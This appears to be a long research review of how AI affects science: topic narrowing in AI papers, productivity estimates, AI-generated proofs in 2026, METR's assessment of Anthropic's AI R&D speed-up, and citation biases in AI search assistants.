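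The model flagged 310,957 papers (0.75% of the total) as using AI. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged. It misclassified, for example, a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty.

That score may overstate the model's accuracy on the full database. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain about ten that used AI, so AI papers probably made up a much larger share of the experts' sample than of the database. If the model wrongly flagged one in 500 papers that didn't use AI, it would add about 82,000 false cases across the 41 million papers, a quarter of all those it flagged.

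The study's definition of AI is also broad. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which statisticians used long before computers. A chemist who asks a chatbot to find papers doesn't count as an AI user unless her paper's title or abstract mentions it. The study is therefore mostly about using AI to analyse data, and only indirectly about using it to find literature.

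### Why users publish three times as much

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, and others took 8.70, a difference of 1.37 years. (The project leader is the last author named on a paper, as is usual in the natural sciences.)

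Much of the gap in output probably comes from selection. Hao and colleagues classify a scientist as an AI user if she has published a paper that uses AI, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do that. Suppose AI has no effect on output, every paper has a 1% chance of using it, and half of scientists write three papers in a decade while the other half write thirty. Each scientist in the first group has a 3% chance of being classified as an AI user, and each in the second has a 26% chance. The AI users would then average 27 papers each and everyone else 15.

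As one of several checks, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had done about as well in their first three years but never used it. The last row of the table shows the two groups in their tenth year.

| Scientists compared | Papers per year, AI users relative to others | Citations per year, AI users relative to others |
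|---|---|---|
| All | 3.02 times | 4.84 times |
| Published at least five years in a row | 2.40 times | 3.88 times |
| Published at least ten years in a row | 2.41 times | 4.31 times |
| Similar first three years | 1.10 times | 1.24 times |

Most of the threefold gap disappears. Gains of 10% in papers and 24% in citations are believable, and a second group who took up AI in their fifth year showed the same pattern. Even these figures may be too high, because the comparison group includes only people who never published an AI paper, which again leaves out some of the most prolific scientists. Two scientists with equal records in year three may also diverge by year four if one has joined a richer laboratory.

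The 1.37-year figure may have a different problem. Because the use of AI has grown quickly, AI users presumably started their careers later on average than other scientists. In data ending in 2025, a scientist who started in 2017 can appear as a new project leader only if she became one within eight years. Recent starters who take longer are missing, which would make AI users look faster at becoming project leaders.

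AI papers also had smaller teams, averaging 5.57 people compared with 6.90. If the papers were otherwise alike, the same number of scientists could write 24% more of them. But the type of research may explain part of the difference, since analysing existing data takes fewer people than running experiments, with or without AI. Junior scientists account for most of the difference in team size, so wider use of AI could mean fewer training places, as Cockburn, Henderson and Stern feared.

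Hao and colleagues found that AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers but scored lower on the disruption index. They conclude that AI papers mostly develop existing fields and seldom start new ones.

### How much ground do the papers cover?

Hao and colleagues measured breadth with SPECTER 2.0, a model that turns titles and abstracts into numbers, as Scholar Inbox does. Each paper gets 768 of them, so it is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, calculated their average position c, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper:

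knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated both steps 1,000 times. Equal samples are necessary because a larger set of papers would usually spread further. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

A single paper can change the extent, which is the distance from the average position to the farthest paper. For example, if five papers lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their average is 4 and the extent is 6. If the last paper moves from 10 to 9, the average falls to 3.8 and the extent to 5.2, a 13% drop, although the other four papers haven't moved. Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which depends on how all the papers are distributed, and it too was lower for AI papers. The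 clustering is therefore not due only to a few unusual papers.

The claim that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study comes from comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Fewer than 1% of the papers used AI. If scientists write AI papers in addition to their other work, their field still covers everything it did before. It narrows only if AI draws people away from topics that nobody else then takes up.

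Papers that share a method probably resemble one another, partly because their abstracts mention it and partly because a method suits some questions better than others. A comparison with papers that share a different method would show how much of the 4.63% narrowing is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology on citations, and found that nanotechnology papers eventually lost their lead while AI papers kept theirs.

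### Lonely crowds

The second collective finding is that papers citing the same earlier work cite each other less when that work is an AI paper. "Follow-on engagement", the share of possible citations among the citing papers that they actually make, was 22% lower around AI papers than around other papers. If n papers cite an original, they can make at most n(n − 1)/2 citations to each other. Ten papers have 45 possible citations, so nine citations would be 20% engagement, and a 22% reduction would leave about seven.

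Hao and colleagues describe the result as star-shaped, with many papers linked to one popular paper but few linked to each other. They call these groups "lonely crowds" and suspect that the papers in them duplicate each other.

The gap in engagement has at least two other possible explanations. One is that AI methods are useful in more fields. Papers that cite AI work spread 3.46% further in subject than papers that cite other work, and a geologist and a cardiologist who borrow the same method have little reason to cite each other. The other is that engagement tends to fall as a paper gains citations. If every citing paper cites one of the others, engagement is 22% with ten citing papers (10 of 45 possible pairs) and 11% with twenty (20 of 190). AI papers have about twice as many citations as other papers, which may explain part of the gap.

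The evidence for duplication has a similar weakness. Among pairs of papers that cite the same original, the closest pair that did not cite each other was 76.5% closer in subject than the closest pair that did. But the sample had ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other, and a larger group is more likely to contain an extremely close pair.

### Fields rich in data

AI needs data, so it might draw scientists to fields that have plenty of it. Hao and colleagues scored each topic by how often its papers used words such as "data" and "dataset," then compared the scores with the share of the topic's papers that used AI. The correlation was 0.24 from 1980 to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and funding had almost no correlation with its use of AI.

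Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by data abundance, which they estimated by counting the word "data". AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers in every tier, so the popularity of AI in data-rich fields doesn't fully explain the narrowing. The word count is a crude measure, though, since AI papers probably use "data" more than others do.

Hao and colleagues also found that, across 252 subfields, breadth had almost no correlation with citations or disruption. They take this to mean that a field loses nothing by being broad. But narrow fields did no worse on these two measures either, so the study gives no direct evidence that narrowing slows discovery.

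### Whole fields and a counterexample

Like Hao and colleagues' study, *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that AI papers were concentrated on fewer topics than other papers, in this case from 2004 to 2024. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tests whether whole fields have narrowed by comparing how much papers within a field differed from one another before and after chatbots arrived in late 2022.

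| Field | Diversity of topics |
|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | Almost flat |
| Computer science | Falling steadily since long before 2022, and slightly more slowly since 2021 |
| Health and life sciences | Falling, and much faster after 2022 |

Only the last row fits the idea that chatbots narrow science, and its timing alone doesn't show that chatbots are the cause. Much of the similarity between papers comes from their format rather than their topics.

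AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape of proteins, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI tools narrow the range of research topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, so AlphaFold moved scientists toward less-studied proteins. It supplied the missing structures, whereas many other AI tools need plentiful data. Laboratories kept determining structures experimentally at almost the same rate, and Hill and Stein found no sign yet of more early drug development on the newly predicted proteins.

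The study's figure is relative, so part of the rise could be work that moved from the second group of proteins to the first. The study is therefore better evidence about the direction of research than about its amount.

Individual AI papers can also be novel even if AI papers as a group cover similar topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on novelty and citations, though the result depends on how scientists use it. Bianchini and colleagues earlier found less novelty in health papers that used neural networks, so the evidence on individual papers is mixed.

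### Two estimates from the same companies

Data on companies have one advantage over Hao and colleagues' data, because they show when each company first installed AI. Besides the rise in patents, Acharya and colleagues found that patents per inventor rose by about 18% three years after adoption, as did patents per dollar of research spending. Adopters hired more inventors, including more who had never patented before. The companies' new patents were 13% further from their earlier technology. The companies therefore moved into areas less familiar to them, but they could all have moved into the same areas.

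The 2026 version of the study estimates that this adds 0.61% to productivity across the American economy, while an undated version by Acharya and colleagues estimates 1.51%.

| | Undated version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' share of the economy | 27% | 8.72% |
| Adopters' gain relative to non-adopters | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| Change at non-adopters | Assumed to be zero | −0.007 |
| Non-adopters' share of the economy | Not used | 9.89% |
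| Gain for the whole economy | 1.51% | 0.61% |

The gains are in logarithms, so 0.085 is about 8.9%. The undated version multiplies the adopters' share, 0.27, by their gain, 0.056, which gives about 0.015. In the 2026 version, adopters gained 0.085 relative to non-adopters, who lost 0.007, so the adopters' own gain was 0.078. The total is 0.0872 × 0.078 − 0.0989 × 0.007, or about 0.006.

Most of the difference comes from the adopters' share of the economy. With a share of 27%, the newer, larger gain would have given more than 2%. Both versions describe the share as adopters' 2015 value added relative to GDP, so it's hard to know which to trust. The estimates of the companies' gains also differ, because the 2026 version first removes changes common to a whole industry in a given year.

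Both figures are one-time gains, not yearly growth rates. In the 2026 version, adopters were ahead by 0.082 one year after adoption, 0.080 after two years and 0.093 after three. If they had gained 0.085 every year, the lead would have reached about 0.25 by the third year. Spread over a decade, 0.61% is about 0.06% a year, almost exactly Acemoglu's estimate. The total would be higher if more companies adopted AI.

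Evidence from inside a single laboratory would help. The best-known example is a 2024 paper on an AI tool in a materials laboratory, but MIT disowned the paper in 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data.

### Discoveries by AI in 2026

In all these studies, a scientist chooses the question and uses AI for part of the work. By late 2026, AI systems were making some discoveries themselves.

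In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes this proof and another from OpenAI, which shows that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI also appeared that month.

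AI research tools can produce large gains in speed. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. The results also seem novel. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that its proof introduces a completely new construction.

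But all of these problems have a precise statement and an answer that a computer can check. If AI makes this kind of problem much easier than others, researchers may concentrate on it, much as earlier AI users concentrated on topics with available data. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out on the same day, so at least some of this effort went into the same problem.

One reported AI discovery in biology is disputed. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the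 same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *The New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

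The dispute affects estimates of how much the agents sped up science, as well as who gets credit. The agents might have saved years if they found the system independently and nobody else was close, but they saved at most a few months if the Copenhagen team was about to publish it.

### Why older data cannot measure this

The company data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Hao and colleagues' data run into 2025, but only 4.8 million of their papers date from 2023 or later, and many of those describe work that began earlier. Their results for these papers match those for earlier decades, though they warn that the evidence is preliminary.

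More recent data alone would not solve the problem, because the usual measures assume that people are the ones using the tools. Papers per scientist means little when 950 agents do the searching and a few people supervise them. Comparing users with non-users also fails if a theorem is available to everyone on the day it appears.

The effect could also change direction as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar subjects easier to work on, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to take on more novel questions. If Gans is right, the narrowing in data from 1980 to 2025 is a poor guide to how stronger systems will affect research.

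### The pace of work at Anthropic

One way to avoid these problems is to measure progress inside an organisation that uses AI heavily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

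The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

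METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic's progress is running at twice the old rate, it would run at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

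This is an estimate of a growth rate, unlike the figures for companies that installed AI. But if the faster pace held for only one year, the lasting gain would be about one extra year of progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

AI development is also an unusually favourable case. Researchers can test a new model in hours, while a drug trial takes years, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

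## Do AI search assistants widen or narrow the literature researchers use?

Many scientists now ask a chatbot to find papers for them. An AI search assistant is a language model that searches the web or the literature and answers in text with sources. Records of what scientists open and cite suggest that assistants lead them to newer and less-cited work, but most experiments on the language models themselves find that they favor famous papers.

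### From a ranked list to a finished answer

With a search engine, a scientist writes the query, scans the list, opens a few results and decides which to use. An AI search assistant does all of this for her. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions. The agent wrote its own queries, received five web pages for each, with up to 10,000 characters of text per page, and could then search again with different words. It made 346 searches, about 2.7 per question. It gathered a median of 12 different pages per question and cited a median of six in its final answer.

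A scientist who reads only the assistant's answer does not see the pages it leaves out. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls this kind of omission a "completely silent bias," because a reader cannot judge a paper she never saw.

Each step could widen or narrow her reading. The assistant may search with a term she would not have typed, from another field, which would help her find work far from her own. But if a thousand scientists ask similar questions, they may all get the same six sources.

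### Visitors from Bing

Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the launch as a natural experiment. Using records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, they compared the change among visitors who came from Bing with the change among those who came from Google.

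After the launch, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to visitors from Google. The papers they opened were also newer, by about two months at the median, and had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find useful material deep in a long text.

Many people who used Bing in 2023 never used its chatbot, and the records do not separate them from those who did. If one visit in ten came through the chatbot and the other nine were unchanged, chatbot users would have had to open books at 3.6 times the old rate to produce the overall rise of 26.3%. If half the visits came through it, chatbot users would have needed only 1.5 times the old rate. So either the chatbot sent a large share of Bing's visitors to arXiv, or something else about Bing or its users also changed. On the other hand, a scientist who got a title from ChatGPT and looked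 it up on Google counts as a Google visitor, which makes the measured difference too small.

### Authors who write with AI

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at what scientists cite. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and on versions of them that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. An author counted as a user of language models from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones. These are the changes after that point, relative to non-users, on arXiv, on bioRxiv (biology) and on SSRN (mainly social science and law):

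| | All three | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +11.9% | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5%, not significant |
| Median age of cited work, in years | −0.379 | −0.436 | −0.222 | −0.422 |
| Citations to the cited work | −2.3% | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9%, not significant |
| Papers posted | | +36.2% | +52.9% | +59.8% |

The 2.3% fall in citations is small, and much of it may come from the shift to newer papers, which have had less time to collect citations. The second and third rows are therefore not independent signs of broader reading.

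The detector identifies AI use in writing, not in searching. A scientist who uses ChatGPT to polish an abstract may still find papers the way she always did. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which scientists who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to use it for other research tasks, such as finding information. So writing with AI is a usable but rough proxy for searching with it. A change of subject could also produce the same pattern. A biologist who starts to apply machine learning to her data will probably write with a chatbot and cite recent papers, whichever search tool she uses.

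Kusumegi and colleagues say plainly that they do not identify causes, and their data end in June 2024.

### How large is the gain in output?

The output gains in the last row of the table probably come more from help with writing than from better search. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by 40.0% among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. We would expect this gap if the main benefit were easier writing in English.

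The size of the gain is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method can show a gain where none exists. Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before her first flagged paper contains only unflagged papers, so it averages 0.7 papers. Later months average 1, so her output seems to rise by 43% although nothing has changed. The comparison group does not cancel this false rise, because its members have no flagged papers in any month.

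Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags that had nothing to do with language models. Converted from logarithms, the average gains were:

| How the analysis dated "adoption" | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data," "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Random flags | 35% |
| AI detector, in a period before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in their reply *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it does not explain the whole gain. When they reran the random flags at their detector's actual flagging rate, the detector's estimate was still 13% to 20% higher, depending on how strict the detector was. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, but that comparison has no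 control group. A stricter comparison, which includes future adopters in the control group, gives 7%. A gain between 7% and 25% therefore looks more plausible than the original figures, and even that may partly reflect who chose to adopt LLMs.

The Bing result avoids this problem because it is dated from Microsoft's launch. The citation results do use the doubtful dating, but the false rise comes from the number of papers an author posts, which has no obvious effect on the average age of her references.

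### Polished writing as a signal of quality

More papers help other scientists only if they can find the good ones. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of preprints' writing from sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

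Publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality and does not show that the additional papers are bad. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that AI-assisted writing in the social and behavioural sciences was associated with about 0.46 more papers per researcher in 2025 and a rise of about 1% in the standing of the journals that published them.

Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and institution if good prose no longer helps them spot careful work. That would strengthen Merton's Matthew effect, even if the search tools had no bias towards famous work.

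### References from memory

The evidence that language models favour famous papers comes mostly from asking them for references without letting them search. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. About 64% of its suggestions existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references.

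In a larger test across many sciences, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, about 275,000 in all (*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*). They could match 43% of the suggestions to real publications. Of those matches, about 90% were among the most cited 10% in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

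This gap could be an illusion if the model invented most of its obscure suggestions, because removing them would leave the famous ones. To check, the team compared the real suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references in each original paper, and the gap remained. The suggestions were as close in subject to each paper as its original references were, and included fewer of the authors' earlier papers. They also included a higher proportion of books, which both lines of research found.

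*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real references from ten language models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while the median paper in the four fields it covered had 50 to 100 citations. This comparison overstates the models' bias toward well-known papers, because human authors also cite papers that are better known than the median.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language technology and asked six models to rewrite each sentence with suitable references. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the original authors had chosen. The gap was widest where the original authors had cited a rival or disagreed with earlier work, because people tend to choose recent, little-known papers for that purpose. The models also wrote fewer sentences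 of this kind, 11% to 17% of the total compared with 19% for the original authors.

The models' references were also older, but the test made that likely because all the papers appeared after the models' training had ended, so a model working from memory could not cite the newest work. The models did reach further than people in one respect, citing more authors who were not closely linked to the writer through joint papers.

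### Choosing among papers on the table

AI search assistants work from search results, so tests in which a model chooses from a given set of papers are closer to actual use. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small AI model to copy a larger one. For each of 120 writing tasks, they showed a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and let it cite at most ten. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

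All eleven models kept choosing the same papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% they would have received if the models had chosen at random. Each paper appeared in about 30 tasks, but between 2 and 20 papers, depending on the model, were never cited. If a model picked ten of 30 papers at random in each task, its chance of never picking a given paper would be (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000.

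Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely preferred the same papers, so using several of them would only partly solve the problem. The best mixture still had 55% of the excess concentration. The test had removed every sign of a paper's fame, so the shared preference came from the titles and abstracts.

Eight experts did 53 of the same tasks between them, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether assistants narrow attention more than people do, but one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks and all the papers were on one subject. Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism.

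Visible signs of prestige also affect which papers AI models recommend. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 queries. They then swapped the authors, journals and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, keeping the titles and abstracts the same. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases, and the changes favoured the papers that now looked more prestigious. In an earlier pilot with three smaller models, the place of publication had the most influence and the authors' institution almost none.

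Some of those changes were probably random, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Selvam and Ghosh generated each answer twice, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a given page changed.

Jinadu and colleagues found that telling models to ignore prestige removed most talk of prestige from their explanations but had a much smaller effect on their choices. A mild version of the instruction even made the three leading commercial models more sensitive to prestige.

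### Does the order of results still matter?

The arXiv and NBER studies showed that human readers pay special attention to the top of a list. Selvam and Ghosh tested whether an AI agent does the same. The agent cited pages in first place 85% of the time and pages in fifth place 43% of the time. Search engines usually put better pages first, which could explain the difference, so Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped their positions and had the agent write the answer again. The higher position raised a page's chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points in the main test but did not raise it in a second test on other questions.

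Layout had a clearer effect. For one page in each pair, Selvam and Ghosh prepared two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received about 0.5 more citations per answer. The total number of citations did not rise, so the layout shifted citations to that page from other sources. It did not clearly change whether the agent cited the page at all.

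If the same holds for scientific literature, small differences in rank should create less popularity feedback when an assistant reads the results than when a person does. But the search engine still determines which five pages the assistant receives, so the assistant cannot use a paper outside those five.

### Why both findings could be true

The studies differ in whether the model could search. Without search, a model lists papers that its training text mentions often, which are the famous ones. Search supplies papers that may not appear in that text. This difference alone could explain why Bing's visitors opened less-cited papers while GPT-4o listed highly cited ones.

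The studies also use different baselines. Kusumegi and colleagues compared Bing's visitors with Google's, while Algaba's team compared a model's suggestions with authors' reference lists. Suppose an author's typical reference has 100 citations, an assistant's typical suggestion has 300, and a typical result on Google's first page has 500. The assistant would then suggest more-cited work than authors choose, but less-cited work than Google shows on its first page.

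Evidence from ordinary web searches fits this explanation. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) both found that AI systems mostly draw on less popular websites than Google's normal results do. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found only 25% overlap between the 100 sites cited most by OpenAI's search tool and the 100 cited most by Google's normal results.

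AI systems may use different sources from Google's without using varied ones. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that on little-known subjects, AI systems relied on a concentrated set of shared sources. The difference between one person's reading and a group's matters here again. Suppose ten scientists each cite three papers. At first, they all cite one classic with 1,000 citations, and each chooses two other papers with 100 citations each. Later, an assistant gives all ten the same three recent papers, which have 50 citations each. Each scientist now has less-cited papers, but the whole group has only three.

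| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations of the cited work | 400 | 50 |
| Different papers cited by the group | 21 | 3 |

These scientists have moved towards newer and less famous work by the measures in Kusumegi and colleagues' study (books, age and citation counts), but the range of papers they use has narrowed sharply by the measure Evans used when he argued that online search narrows science. The study of arXiv visitors and authors did not measure how much different people's choices overlapped, so it cannot rule out the pattern that Alemohammad and colleagues found.

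Researchers also choose which of an assistant's suggestions to cite. A researcher may reject the famous papers because she already knows them and keep the unfamiliar ones, which would make her reference list more varied than the assistant's suggestions.

### Are scientists moving into new fields?

Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, up to 2025. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Papers also spread more evenly over more than 3,000 topics in the major fields, and scientists who left their own field moved into a wider range of other fields. These last two changes suggest that scientists were not all crowding onto the same new subjects.

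This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, who compared papers that used AI as a research method with other papers, while Zheng and colleagues studied all scientists and looked for signs of AI in their writing. But papers can cover more topics and still cite the same few works within each one.

The broadening after 2022 is weak evidence about assistants, because other events could explain it. Authors whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing had already worked in more fields before ChatGPT existed, and the gap then grew, which Zheng and colleagues describe as selection plus reinforcement. The increase was also largest among scientists in poorer countries where English is not the main language, and Zheng and colleagues think Chinese authors probably account for most of that.

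Having co-authors from more fields may explain part of the change. By 2025 the average scientist's co-authors came from 5.2 fields, compared with 4.4 if the earlier trend had continued. But among scientists who used AI more heavily in their writing, a scientist's own range of fields depended less on that of her co-authors, and the link weakened further after 2022. This would be expected if software had begun to do some of what co-authors from other fields do, although these figures cannot show that it did.

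### Deep research tools

A deep research tool is an AI search assistant that runs many searches, follows references from one paper to the next and writes a long report. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built one and tested it on 250 computer science papers. For each paper, it read the full text, wrote queries for three databases, followed the references in the results and ranked what it found. The tool found over 80% of the cited papers, while plain keyword search never found more than about 15%.

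That figure is for a list of up to 10,000 candidates, more than anyone would read. The first 100 results of the best version contained 22% of the cited papers, and the first 1,000 contained 52%. Following references may also favour well-known work, because heavily cited papers are easier to reach that way.

The tool's references were less tied to the authors' personal contacts. The authors cited themselves or a past co-author in 5.1% of cases, while the two best versions of the tool cited these people in about 2%. A separate language model rated 51% of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the tool's. But that model had only titles and abstracts, so it gave low ratings to references that authors include for a method or software.

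Commercial tools did worse in an early test. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's products relied mostly on survey papers and summaries and were below average at finding the more valuable research. The test used few reports, and both companies have updated their tools often.

No published study appears to have measured whether scientists with deep research tools produce more or better work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the main studies of AI and scientific output did not measure autonomous agents or check whether results were correct. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before these tools arrived. They expect later systems to have much larger effects, which could strengthen or reverse the patterns they found.

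## Why did measures of research productivity fall while search improved?

Since the 1990s scientists have gained online archives, full-text search and now assistants that read papers for them. Yet economic growth per researcher has fallen for decades, and by one well-known measure new papers and patents have become less likely to replace older work. If better search speeds up discovery, either something else has outweighed its benefits or the measures are partly wrong, and there is evidence for both. Online search probably didn't cause most of the decline, because much of the decline came before scientists searched online.

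### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tracked research productivity, or growth per researcher. For the American economy, they measured growth by total factor productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. From the 1930s to the 2000s, the number of researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall reflects the rise in the number of researchers, because growth itself fell by less than half. The spending figures include software, books and films, so some of the extra researchers in the estimate were not doing research.

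Research productivity can seem to fall across a whole economy even if it holds steady within each product, because the number of products grows. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at particular technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for almost half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and about 10% a year for the average company in a large sample. According to Chicago Booth, the business school, companies would need 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to achieve the same growth.

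The fall was slowest in the period when online search arrived. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity fell by a factor of 8.0 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. The rest follows by division:

| Period | Fall in research productivity | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 5.4% |
| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 7.7% |
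| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 2.7% |

Research productivity even rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when economic growth picked up. Search engines can have contributed little to that rise, since Google launched only in 1998. But the long fall shown in the table is also hard to attribute to them, because it had been going on for fifty years.

Measured research productivity could also fall even if search helped researchers a great deal. If a search engine raised every researcher's productivity by 10% once, and other forces kept cutting it by 5.1% a year, productivity would be back where it started in about two years. The measure could fall even if search raised growth permanently. In the growth model described earlier, wider reach raises long-run growth from 2% to 2.2% a year when the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Growth per researcher still falls by 1% a year after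 that, because growth is constant and the number of researchers keeps rising.

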